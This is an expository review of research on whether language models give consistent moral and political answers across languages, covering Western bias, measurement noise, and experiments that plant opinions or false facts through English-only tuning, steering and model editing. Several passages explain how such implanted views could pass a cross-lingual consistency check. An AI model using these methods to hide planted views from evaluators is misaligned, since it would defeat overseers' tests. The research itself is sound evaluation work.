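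Grok and Qwen have the same agreement rate for different reasons. Grok voted no on most proposals in every language, so random votes with the same share of yes and no in each language would have matched in all four on about 61% of referendums. For Qwen, which voted yes about half the time, the figure is about 12%. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.57 for Grok and 0.81 for Qwen. The study also left refusals out of the comparison. Mistral refused to vote on 42% of the referendums in Romansh, so there were fewer chances for its votes to differ, and they still matched only half the time.

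GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement across languages may partly come from memory. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and the model's votes in German matched the actual result 97.9% of the time. If a model remembers that a proposal failed, it may vote no in every language, which would make its answers consistent without any political judgment. As evidence against this, the study compares referendums held before and after each model's release. Models with at least eight referendums after their release did not match the results significantly less often on those votes. But the examples given are Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, released in spring 2025, and neither has especially consistent answers. Ruling out memory for GPT-5.4 would require votes held after its training ended.

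Three generations of OpenAI models answered Levy Yeyati and colleagues' questionnaire, allowing a more direct comparison over time. Measured as a straight-line distance across the two axes, the French results were 6.4 points from the English ones for GPT-3.5, 2.6 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for GPT-5.2. The Spanish results were 2.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points from the English ones. This apparent steady narrowing depends partly on the questionnaire's wording. With the reworded questionnaires, the distances were 4.6, 3.2 and 3.1 for French and 0.7, 2.4 and 1.0 for Spanish, so the oldest model had the smallest gap between Spanish and English.

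Of the nine models Li and colleagues tested, GLM-4.6, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest flip rates, at 16% to 19%. All four are large models. Qwen3-235B is also large, but it flipped 23.4% of its verdicts, slightly more than Nemotron-Nano-9B, which has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters.

Farid and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, but they measured scores against the labels rather than agreement across languages. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher in most languages, with especially large gains in Arabic and Hindi that narrowed the gap with English. In the Gemma 4 family, by contrast, English and Spanish scores held steady or improved slightly with size, while the largest model scored lower in Arabic and Hindi than some smaller ones.

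Two earlier studies using the Political Compass found that larger models varied more between languages. One tested fifteen models in 33 languages, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the smaller models were more stable. The other tested seven open models in fourteen languages, and the larger models had significantly different scores in more pairs of languages. Debevc and colleagues' warning about random answers suggests a possible reason. A small model that barely responds to the content of the test will score near the centre in every language, and a somewhat larger one will begin to express opinions before it can express the same ones in every language. If so, agreement on such scales could first fall and later rise as models improve.

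The evidence suggests that the most capable models give more consistent answers across languages, but the trend is uneven. The strongest result comes from 48 votes in one country, and three of the four languages tested were German, French and Italian, for which training text is plentiful. None of these studies gives a similar figure for a leading model on moral dilemmas in languages such as Hindi or Arabic.

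### What rising agreement would mean

If agreement does rise with capability, users of more capable models would be less likely to get opposite advice just because they write in different languages. The rise would also suggest that these models make fewer language-specific errors, such as misreading a story in Hindi.

Greater agreement across languages wouldn't show that models' judgments are more often right, because agreement also rises when a model starts to make the same errors in every language. Changes in how models reason could raise agreement without improving judgment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning language had about twice as much effect on the overall share of "at fault" verdicts as the story's language. If developers made a model reason in English whatever language the user wrote in, that larger effect would disappear from any comparison between users' languages.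 The model would look more consistent, but it might only be applying the judgments it makes when reasoning in English to every user. Training a model to hold a fixed position on a topic could also make its answers match across languages.

As models become more capable, their moral judgments could also become more consistent across languages while moving further from people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of 116 short moral stories with those of a representative sample of Americans. For each developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. The study doesn't compare languages, and the American ratings don't establish which judgments are correct, but the result is a reason not to treat growing consistency as evidence that models are getting closer to what people think.

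To measure the trend properly, researchers could give successive models from one developer the same questions, including some about events after their training ended, and record the language each model reasons in. They would also need to repeat and reword the questions within each language to see how much the answers vary when the language stays the same. As matches become routine, testers will learn more from the few questions on which answers still differ, such as the one referendum on which GPT-5.4 changed its vote.

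## When the answers agree, whose view do they express?

AI models usually answer moral questionnaires more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere, even when the questions are in another language. On some subjects, though, their answers don't match average opinion in any country.

To find out whose view a model expresses, researchers give it questions that thousands of people have already answered. Many come from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and ethics in dozens of countries. In one part, people rate actions such as divorce or taking a bribe from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

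### Chinese models, American answers

If models took their values from the country that built them, Chinese models would answer like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this with ten American and ten Chinese models. They used 19 of the survey's ethical questions and a 36-item moral questionnaire, which measures how much people value care, equality, reward for merit, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and averaged the answers. They compared these with answers from people in both countries, just over 500 in each for the moral questionnaire and more than 2,300 in each for the survey.

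Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. To remove this difference, the researchers subtracted each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's ratings and divided the results by their standard deviation. They did the same for the models, and then calculated the cosine similarity between each model and each person:

similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the model's and the person's adjusted ratings on question i. A similarity of 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Because of the adjustment, this is the same as the ordinary correlation coefficient. An invented example with four questions shows how it works:

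| | Divorce | Casual sex | Hitting a child | Taking a bribe | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | |
| Person A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Person B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

Person A is stricter than the model about divorce and casual sex but still has a similarity of almost 1, because both rank the actions in the same order. Person B, unlike the model, finds hitting a child more acceptable than divorce. The measure therefore shows which actions a respondent condemns more, but not how strict the respondent is overall.

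All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their average similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than to American ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.29) than for American models (about 0.32). On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

Asking in Chinese made little difference. When the questions were in the participants' own language, the similarity between their answers and the models' rose by 0.042 on the survey and 0.017 on the moral questionnaire. The gap of 0.30 already includes this effect, because Haslett and colleagues compared the Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese. Telling a model that it was Chinese or American had a similarly small effect.

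A few questions accounted for much of the difference on the survey. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. On the moral questionnaire, the main difference was that the models and the Americans rated statements about care especially highly.

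The survey result is based on 15 models, because the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused to answer some of the questions. The moral questionnaire is harder to interpret, because even the average Chinese answers to it were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. All 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than this Chinese average did, but the survey is clearer evidence because its average Chinese answers were closer to Chinese people's answers than to Americans'.

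In reviewing earlier work, Haslett and colleagues remark that newer and larger models answer ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages, and that this stability implies a persistent Western bias. But stability alone means only that a model's answers in Chinese lean the same way as its answers in English. The conclusion follows if the English answers are also close to American opinion, and the experiment gives good reason to think that they are. But the researchers did not test whether more consistent models lean further towards the West. A model whose answers in the two languages match on 80% of questions could still differ on exactly the 20% that divide Americans from Chinese people.

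### Western on some subjects, but not on all

Vicario and colleagues compared public opinion in dozens of countries with the answers of one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it 13 questions about what is justifiable, in the languages used for each country's surveys. They did not name the country, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant. Where a survey had used several languages, they weighted the model's answers accordingly. For Switzerland, answers in German make up about 70% of the score, those in French 25% and those in Italian 5%.

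The model's answers varied a good deal between languages but did not match local opinion well. They matched it best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. Within each group, the gaps between countries were slightly larger than in the surveys, unless the countries shared a language.

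Some of the convergence comes from the design. English accounts for all of Britain's score and 86% of Kenya's, so the two scores will be similar whatever the model answers.

The convergence also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Public opinion | The model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery, false benefit claims | Disapproving, to varying degrees | Near "never justifiable" almost everywhere |
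| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | More accepting in Western countries | Close to typical Western levels in all languages |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Varied, including among Western countries | Varied, with no strong division between the West and the rest |
| Political violence | Disapproving nearly everywhere | More varied than public opinion, and often mid-scale |

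Most of the convergence between Western and other countries came from the second group, which includes several of the topics on which Americans and Chinese people differed in Haslett and colleagues' study. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of this convergence. In one passage they describe the model as stricter than non-Western publics, but if its answers cluster at Western levels and Western publics are more accepting, it should usually be more permissive than non-Western publics.

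The model condemned civic offences more strongly than almost any population did. It was therefore not repeating the average view of Americans or of anyone else, but it may have been giving the most common individual answer. Suppose 70% of people in a country rate taking a bribe at 1 and the other 30% rate it at 5 on average. The national average is then 2.2 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5). A model that always answers 1 agrees with most people but looks stricter than the national average.

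On political violence, the model's answers varied more between languages than people's answers vary between countries, so variation across languages doesn't prove that a model has learned how cultures differ. But this domain has only one question, and the researchers suspect that the model's answers depended on how it interpreted "political violence".

### How much does the language change?

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) used 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", instead of a questionnaire. They had four models answer, in English and in Chinese, whether they agreed with each statement. They then turned the answers into scores on six cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance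 of unequal power.

Most scores did not differ statistically significantly between the two languages. The exceptions included GPT-4.1's scores for avoiding uncertainty and for long-term thinking, and DeepSeek-R1's for unequal power and long-term thinking. The researchers worry that models may be giving everyone answers from one cultural profile.

However, a lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the answers were the same. Only 24 statements concerned long-term thinking. GPT-4.1's indulgence score moved by 0.32 on a scale from −2 to +2, but the researchers did not report this as significant. They did count a change of 0.09 in DeepSeek's score for long-term thinking, although a single changed answer could shift the score by about that much.

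Negru and colleagues also concluded that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them, which seems to contradict Haslett and colleagues. But Negru's team based that comparison only on statements on which the American and Chinese models had disagreed, which can show the direction of the difference between the two groups but not its overall size. When the team used all the relevant statements, DeepSeek looked more American than Chinese on several dimensions. Chinese models could be slightly closer to Chinese opinion than American models are, as Haslett and colleagues also found on the survey, even if both groups are closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

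In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) give the strongest evidence that language matters. They asked models 144 questions from the World Values Survey, requesting a percentage for each possible answer instead of a single choice. They scored how closely these percentages matched the answers people in each country gave, with 1 as a perfect match. Switching from English to the country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837.

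The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 improved more, from 0.817 to 0.850. Its English answers scored 0.897 against American opinion, so asking in Chinese closed about two-fifths of the gap. Language may matter more here than when a model is asked for a rating, because a request for percentages prompts it to describe a population instead of giving its own judgment.

Being close to American opinion does not by itself prove that a model leans American. Liu and colleagues calculated the average opinion of all the countries, and it was about as close to American opinion as DeepSeek's answers were, so a model that always gave the world average would look rather American too. But DeepSeek's answers were further than that average was from opinion in most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt and Myanmar, and closer to opinion in some rich ones.

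*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a job abroad that would mean leaving ageing parents. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

When the prompt did not name a country, the models gave similarly individualist advice in most languages. The average score was 4.23 in English and between 3.90 and 4.10 in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Only Hindi was much lower, at 3.15.

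When users did name their country, asking in the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. If these shifts came from knowledge of local values, they would probably go in the same direction. But the study used only ten machine-translated dilemmas, and the models that scored the advice may share the leanings of the models that gave it.

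### Which Westerners?

Americans hold a wide range of opinions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a finding by Santurkar and others that models tuned with human feedback came closest to the views of wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. The closest population can also be European. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that had to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that placed them among the Catholic countries of Europe on a map of cultural values. Those answers were also much less varied than real people's.

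The lack of variety extends beyond questionnaires. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated each summary into 14 languages. Three people per language wrote down the moral of each story, giving 588 human answers, and several models did the same. A story can have more than one reasonable moral. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works hard and then refuses to share its food, so a reader might conclude either that hard work is rewarded or that those who have plenty should share.

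GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were closer in meaning to a human's than two humans' morals were to each other. Wu and Piper suggest that these models produce answers near the centre of the human range. Human evaluators liked the models' morals, but these varied much less between languages than the human ones did and drew on a narrower set of values.

Language also explained little of the variety in the human answers, which differed mostly from person to person. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers from two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. For two people writing in the same language, the average was only about 0.01 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A model that gave one moral per language, perfectly matched to each country's average reader, would therefore still leave out most of what readers think.

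*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) compared models with people in 19 cultural settings and likewise found that the models understated moral differences between cultures. Larger models did not consistently represent these differences better.

Asking for a particular country's view does not reliably solve the problem. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a study by Zewail and others in which models estimated how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. The researchers compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Morocco and Indonesia. The underestimates persisted when the researchers asked in local languages.

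### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

A model's answer to a survey question may depend on chance or on the wording of the prompt. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad tested how much this matters for the cultural map that many researchers use. The map has two axes. One runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad gave its ten questions to 12 models, varying the random seed, the tone of the prompt and the description of the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

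NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers across random seeds plus their standard deviation across prompts. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that a model's own answers varied more by this measure than the averages did between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer on 25 of 29 reworded prompts.

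These results undermine claims that one model is more Western than another, or that a model's values are those of a particular country. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that models as a group lean towards the West, because σ_culture measures differences between models, not between models and people. Suppose all the models rate divorce between 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise totals 0.4. The ratio of noise to σ_culture is then 1.33, so we can't tell which model is the most permissive, but we can tell that all of them are more permissive than a country whose average is 3. If the models agreed more closely, the ratio would be higher.

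Nguyen and Ahmad confirmed the Western lean. All ten models they could place on the map, including four from China, were in the self-expressive half. They could not place the other two because each refused at least one question. One, a Llama model, did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion. Such refusals are a serious problem for these studies because models often decline the questions that best distinguish cultures.

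This study used only English prompts, so it can't show whether the lean persists in other languages. Haslett and colleagues' results with Chinese prompts suggest that it does, but they did not vary the tone. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also cites research in which rewording changed models' survey answers. But when Liu and colleagues changed the order of the options or the examples in the prompt, the pattern of which countries each model matched best hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. The evidence from story morals and personal advice doesn't depend on survey questions, though it has other weaknesses.

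Nguyen and Ahmad are more sceptical of the usual explanation, that models lean towards the West because of their training text. They argue that if this were true, a model trained for another culture should move towards that culture. The Chinese models did not clearly do so, and AceGPT, which had extra training in Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride and had no position on the map. But a refusal isn't evidence either way, and a model made in China may have been trained on a great deal of English text.

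Haslett and colleagues think the amount of English text is probably one cause. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones. Preference tuning is another possible cause, since training a model to avoid harm could explain its high ratings for care.

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) offers some evidence that political leanings start in pretraining. Lerner and Yvon measured how well models could predict the words of party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. The models generally predicted social-democratic texts better than far-right and nationalist ones, and this pattern barely changed after developers tuned the models to follow instructions. However, predicting a party's words well is not the same as agreeing with them, and a party with an unusual vocabulary would be harder to predict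 whatever its policies.

### A different view is not always a wrong one

None of these studies measures the shared error b in the formula for a model's score, s_l = t + b + e_l. They measure the distance between a model's score and a population's average opinion. That average may be mistaken too. If we write it as t + a, where a is the population's own error, the distance is

s_l − (t + a) = b − a + e_l

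The gap between a model's answers and a population's opinions doesn't show how far either is from the right answer. Suppose a model rates an action at 3 and a country's average is 5. The model may be 2 points too strict, the population may be 2 points too lenient, or both may be wrong. If a model's answers are close to American opinion, its error is about the same as the Americans' error, which could be large or zero.

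For example, the models in Haslett and colleagues' study rated corporal punishment as less justifiable than the Chinese participants did, but the survey can't show whether that difference is an error. Someone who thinks that hitting children is wrong everywhere will say that the models were closer to the truth. A relativist who judges by the standards of the population in question will count any departure from its view as an error.

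In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a doctor has advised someone with severe anxiety to see a therapist, but the person's family says this would bring shame on them. He used each country's answers to a survey question about religion to decide how individualist the advice ought to be. This gave Nigeria a score of 1.09, almost as collectivist as his scale allows. A model that told an anxious Nigerian to see the therapist would count as far too individualist, though it might well be giving good advice. This dilemma contributes to his main result, that the models were 0.76 points more individualist than local values.

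If a model is asked to report what people think, it makes a mistake when its answer departs from their view, for example by underestimating how much Moroccans care about purity. Surveys can provide reference answers for what Moroccans think, but not for whether they are right.

Even if the Western view is correct on some question, a model may hold it only because most of its training text was in English. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages and asking them the same moral questions.

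## Can a view taught in one language pass the check in all of them?

Training identical models from scratch on different mixtures of languages would be expensive. It is much cheaper to take a finished model, teach it a new view in English only, and ask for its opinion in other languages.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested this in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They trained two small models on English party manifestos, shifting each model once towards the left and once towards the right. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages.

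### From English manifestos to five languages

The researchers first asked 15 existing models whether they agreed with 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are European websites that compare a voter's views with those of the parties.

To find out which models had stable opinions, the researchers asked for each answer 30 times. They also reworded the statements, negated them, replaced them with their opposites, varied the instructions and reversed the order of the answer options. This produced 516,240 answers per model and language. Only six models passed at least half of the stability tests on average, and the researchers dropped the other nine.

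Across the six, the overall political stance in the other four languages did not differ significantly from that in English. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models' answers favoured more in German, Italian and Spanish. Surveys show that average political positions vary considerably between European countries, so the models were not reproducing national differences.

This agreement could arise because a model applies one set of opinions in every language, or because it has a separate set for each language and the sets happen to match. Changing its opinions in English can tell us which, since its opinions in the other languages should also change if it has one set, but not if it has several.

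Weeber and colleagues chose two of the six models, Phi-3.5 (about three billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (about eight billion). They collected 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from manifestos in seven English-speaking countries, and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which made 20,000 examples. They then used preference tuning to make a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and for the right-wing version they reversed this. Half the preferred answers were "agree" and half were "disagree", so a model could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

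In all five languages, the left-wing versions moved left and the right-wing versions moved right on most of the eight policy issues. The move to the right was larger because the models had started on the left. After tuning, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. The right-wing version of Llama-3.1-8B differed significantly between languages on one issue, expanding the welfare state, and slightly on financial policy.

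The share of French answers that were clearly "agree" or "disagree" fell from 98% before tuning to 87% afterwards, and the Spanish share fell by about as much. The English share fell only from 99% to 96%. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover all six models and the later ones only the tuned versions. One possible reason for the drops in French and Spanish is that models tuned only on English sometimes replied in English.

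The tuning also had less effect on what the models wrote freely than on which statements they agreed with. The researchers asked for short opinion pieces on subjects such as privatisation and policing, and had a larger model rate their political leaning. Nearly all versions still leaned left, including those tuned to the right, though these leaned left the least.

### Opposite views, equal agreement

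Weeber and colleagues turned a single model into something close to the pair imagined earlier, two that were each consistent across languages but contradicted each other about keeping promises.

In the formula for a model's score, tuning that affects all languages equally adds the same amount, d, to each of them:

s_l = t + b + d + e_l

When a tester compares two languages, d cancels out along with t and b, so the gap between them is the same as before. The table shows invented scores for the statement "The government should raise unemployment benefits", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree):

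| Version | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing (d = +2) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Original (d = 0) | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Right-wing (d = −4) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

All three versions do equally well on the check. If the statement has a right answer, at most one version can be close to it, and if that answer is 5, none is close. A tester who compared the right-wing version with the original would notice the change at once, but that comparison is between models, and it would not show which was better.

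The actual result is a little less clear-cut than the table, because Weeber and colleagues compared average stances on each issue, and mismatches on individual statements may have cancelled out.

If a view spreads only partly, the check has a chance of catching it. Suppose teaching a view in English moves the English score by D points and moves the score in another language by a fraction r of that. If the two scores matched before, the gap between them is now

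(1 − r) × D

With D = 4 and r = 0.25, the gap is 3 points, which a tester would probably notice. If r = 1, there is no gap. The check's usefulness against a taught view therefore depends on how completely such views spread between languages. They should spread relatively easily among five Western European languages with plenty of training text.

### Beyond Western Europe

Weeber and colleagues expected languages with less training text to follow English even more closely, because a model would have little else to draw on. The results in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) seem to count against this. The researchers tuned models on text in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, then tested them in 13 languages, including Bengali, Greek, Tagalog and Turkish. The models were versions of Google's mT5 with at most 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers turned questions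 from the World Values Survey into 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one about whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work. How many answers changed, and in which direction, depended mostly on the test language. The researchers speculate that the models store cultural information separately for each language.

However, the researchers only trained the models to fill in missing words in text from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia and news articles, and did not teach them any opinions. Wikipedia text changed roughly as many answers as politically slanted news did, up to about a third, so much of the change was probably disturbance from the tuning itself. Within each test language, the answers to mostly the same questions changed whichever language the researchers tuned the models in, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one tuning language. That is what one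 would expect if the models had been close to undecided on those questions before the tuning.

Choenni and colleagues also report that after tuning in a single language, the answers in the 13 test languages became very similar. This fits with the finding that different languages moved in different directions, since answers in one language might rise from 3 to 5 while those in another fall from 7 to 5. So their results don't rule out that training in one language can bring answers in the others into agreement.

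Other experiments have reached further from Western Europe, although none of them repeats the manifesto experiment with a leading model. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B without any training. They fed it 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they averaged the activity over the liberal texts (μ₁) and over the conservative ones (μ₀), and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

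v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

While the model was answering a political questionnaire, the researchers added a multiple of v to the output of the 256 heads that best distinguished the two kinds of text. This moved the answers towards the chosen side in English, and also in French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. But with one setting, the number of unusable Turkish answers rose from fewer than one to about 33 out of 62.

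Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that such directions are not comparable between languages. They asked political questions in 33 languages, got noticeably different answers, and designed a method that first rotates the model's activity in each language to line up with English. But different answers alone don't show that the directions differ. The model's answers in two languages can sit at different points on the same left–right axis, and a push along that axis would then move both.

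Preference tuning in English can also change behaviour other than opinions. According to a summary in *Pak3H* (2026), English-only tuning in one experiment cut the toxic share of a small multilingual model's output from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. It adds that such experiments have not tested how well the training carries over to culturally distant languages with little text.

A result in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) suggests that a view taught in one language may not carry over well to others. The researchers used preference tuning to give a model the habit of asking questions. The habit held up in Spanish and English, where 60.0% and 48.5% of replies contained a question, but it weakened severely in more distant or less represented languages. They attribute this to the way the model splits words in those languages into many small pieces. A habit of asking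 questions is not a moral view, but the result is evidence against Weeber and colleagues' expectation that languages with less text would follow English more closely.

### Views that stay in one language

Some political views remain tied to the language in which the model presumably learned them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. More generally, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers acknowledge that this second result is a correlation, but they attribute the pattern to government influence over the text that models learn from.

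The pattern also appears in models that process both images and text. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), 16% of answers to Chinese prompts framed the subject in line with the Chinese state's position, compared with 6% of answers to English prompts. The increase was similar across model families, regardless of their country of origin. A cross-lingual check would detect some of these differences.

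The same check could miss a national slant that developers introduced after pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias in seven families of models mainly to post-training. The post-trained version of Qwen, a Chinese model, favoured China in both English and Chinese, and more strongly in English. Switching from English to Chinese prompts moved five of the seven post-trained models further towards China and two away from it, a split that could easily be chance. Post-training may therefore be more likely than pretraining text to produce a view that appears in every language, although the evidence covers few models and subjects.

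### Planting false facts

Researchers had already run similar experiments with facts. These are easier to interpret, because the researcher knows that the planted answer is false.

In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) first measured how consistently a model answered the same questions in different languages. They had the model rank about ten possible answers to each question in each language, then scored how much the rankings overlapped, giving most weight to the top answers. A wrong answer counted as consistent if the model gave it in both languages. They then used model editing, which changes a small part of the network to replace one stored fact. They edited BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with three billion parameters, so that it would complete the English prompt "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft".

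The last two columns of the table give Microsoft's share of the combined score for Apple and Microsoft:

| Language | Consistency with English (0–100) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5% | 81% |
| Spanish | 52 | 7% | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 49 | 1% | 76% |
| Hungarian | 26 | 5% | 19% |
| Greek | 24 | 1% | 9% |

The false fact spread to the two languages that had agreed with English most often and barely reached the other two. Agreement from those first two languages would also have seemed the most reassuring. The Spanish and English answers matched before the edit, when both were right, and still matched after it, when both were wrong.

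Qi and colleagues planted only six facts, and these could spread partially to other languages. When they taught the model in English that Samsung made Sandy Bridge, an Intel processor, Samsung's share in Greek rose from 7% to 45%. They suspect that facts spread mainly through word fragments that languages share, since language pairs with more shared fragments were more consistent. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, later found that a shared script helps but is not necessary.

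### One vote or two?

Editing a model can help show whether two matching answers depend on each other. Suppose a model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia in both English and Hindi. The tester edits the model so that its English answer becomes "Sydney", then asks again in Hindi. If the Hindi answer also changes to "Sydney", both answers probably relied on the same stored fact, and the match should count as little more than one vote. If the Hindi answer is still "Canberra", the model probably has a separate route to it. The tester needs to plant a particular false answer because a clumsy edit could damage the model and change the Hindi answer to something random.

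Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, did this on a large scale. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. For each language, they took 500 facts that a model knew, planted a plausible false answer to each, and looked for that answer in the other languages. They then compared two percentages for each pair of languages:

agreement = facts known in both languages / facts known in the first

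spread = false answers that appear in the second language / false answers successfully planted in the first

For BLOOM-7B, agreement between languages with different scripts averaged 36% and spread averaged 8.4%. Even if every false answer that spread was about a fact the model had known in both languages, the edits would have spread for less than a quarter of such facts (8.4/36). So the model seems to store most of the matching facts separately in each language. For Mistral-7B, agreement between languages that share a script was 55% and spread was 38%, so up to about two-thirds of the matches could have come from a single stored copy of the fact.

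More agreement between languages did not always mean more sharing. Answers in Cyrillic-script languages, such as Russian and Bulgarian, agreed more with answers in Latin-script languages than with one another, yet false answers spread more easily among the Cyrillic-script languages. A tester who used agreement to estimate dependence would have ranked these pairs in the wrong order.

A false answer that fails to spread is weaker evidence than one that spreads. Ifergan and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to the same answer, and an edit may block only one of them. The edit might also have tied the false answer to the wording of the English question without changing the underlying fact. Edits can have side effects too. After them, the models still correctly answered only a little over 70% of the unrelated questions they had got right before. All the models had seven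 billion parameters, and larger ones may store facts differently.

Moral judgments are harder to edit than a fact such as who employed Steve Jobs. A judgment about a landlord or an unfaithful friend depends on many general attitudes, so there may be no single stored item to replace. The manifesto experiment comes closest to such an edit, but it is less precise. Tuning on 20,000 examples could teach a model to answer like a left-wing party in any language, overriding opinions it had previously stored separately. The experiment therefore shows that English training can produce agreement across languages, but it doesn't prove that the agreement the researchers found before tuning arose in the same way.

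### Separate copies of one source

The editing test shows whether changing one answer also changes the other, but not where the model learned them. Suppose an English encyclopedia gives the wrong date for a battle, and a Hindi website translates the article. A model could learn the date separately from each and store it in two places. Editing the English date would then leave the Hindi one unchanged, so the two answers would pass the test and seem independent, even though both come from the encyclopedia's mistake.

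The same can happen with values. Weeber and colleagues cite Naous and others (2024), who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic. These models had no English training text, so the bias must have come from the Arabic text, perhaps because much of the Arabic on the web is translated or covers Western subjects. Training on machine-translated text could create many more separately stored copies of English-language views.

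Training a separate model for each language would not guarantee independence either. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language, using texts that were not translations of one another. The researchers could still map the models' internal representations onto one another, and the match was closer when the models were larger, had more data or had learned related languages. Zhou and colleagues argue that the similarity comes from the structure of language and the information it carries.

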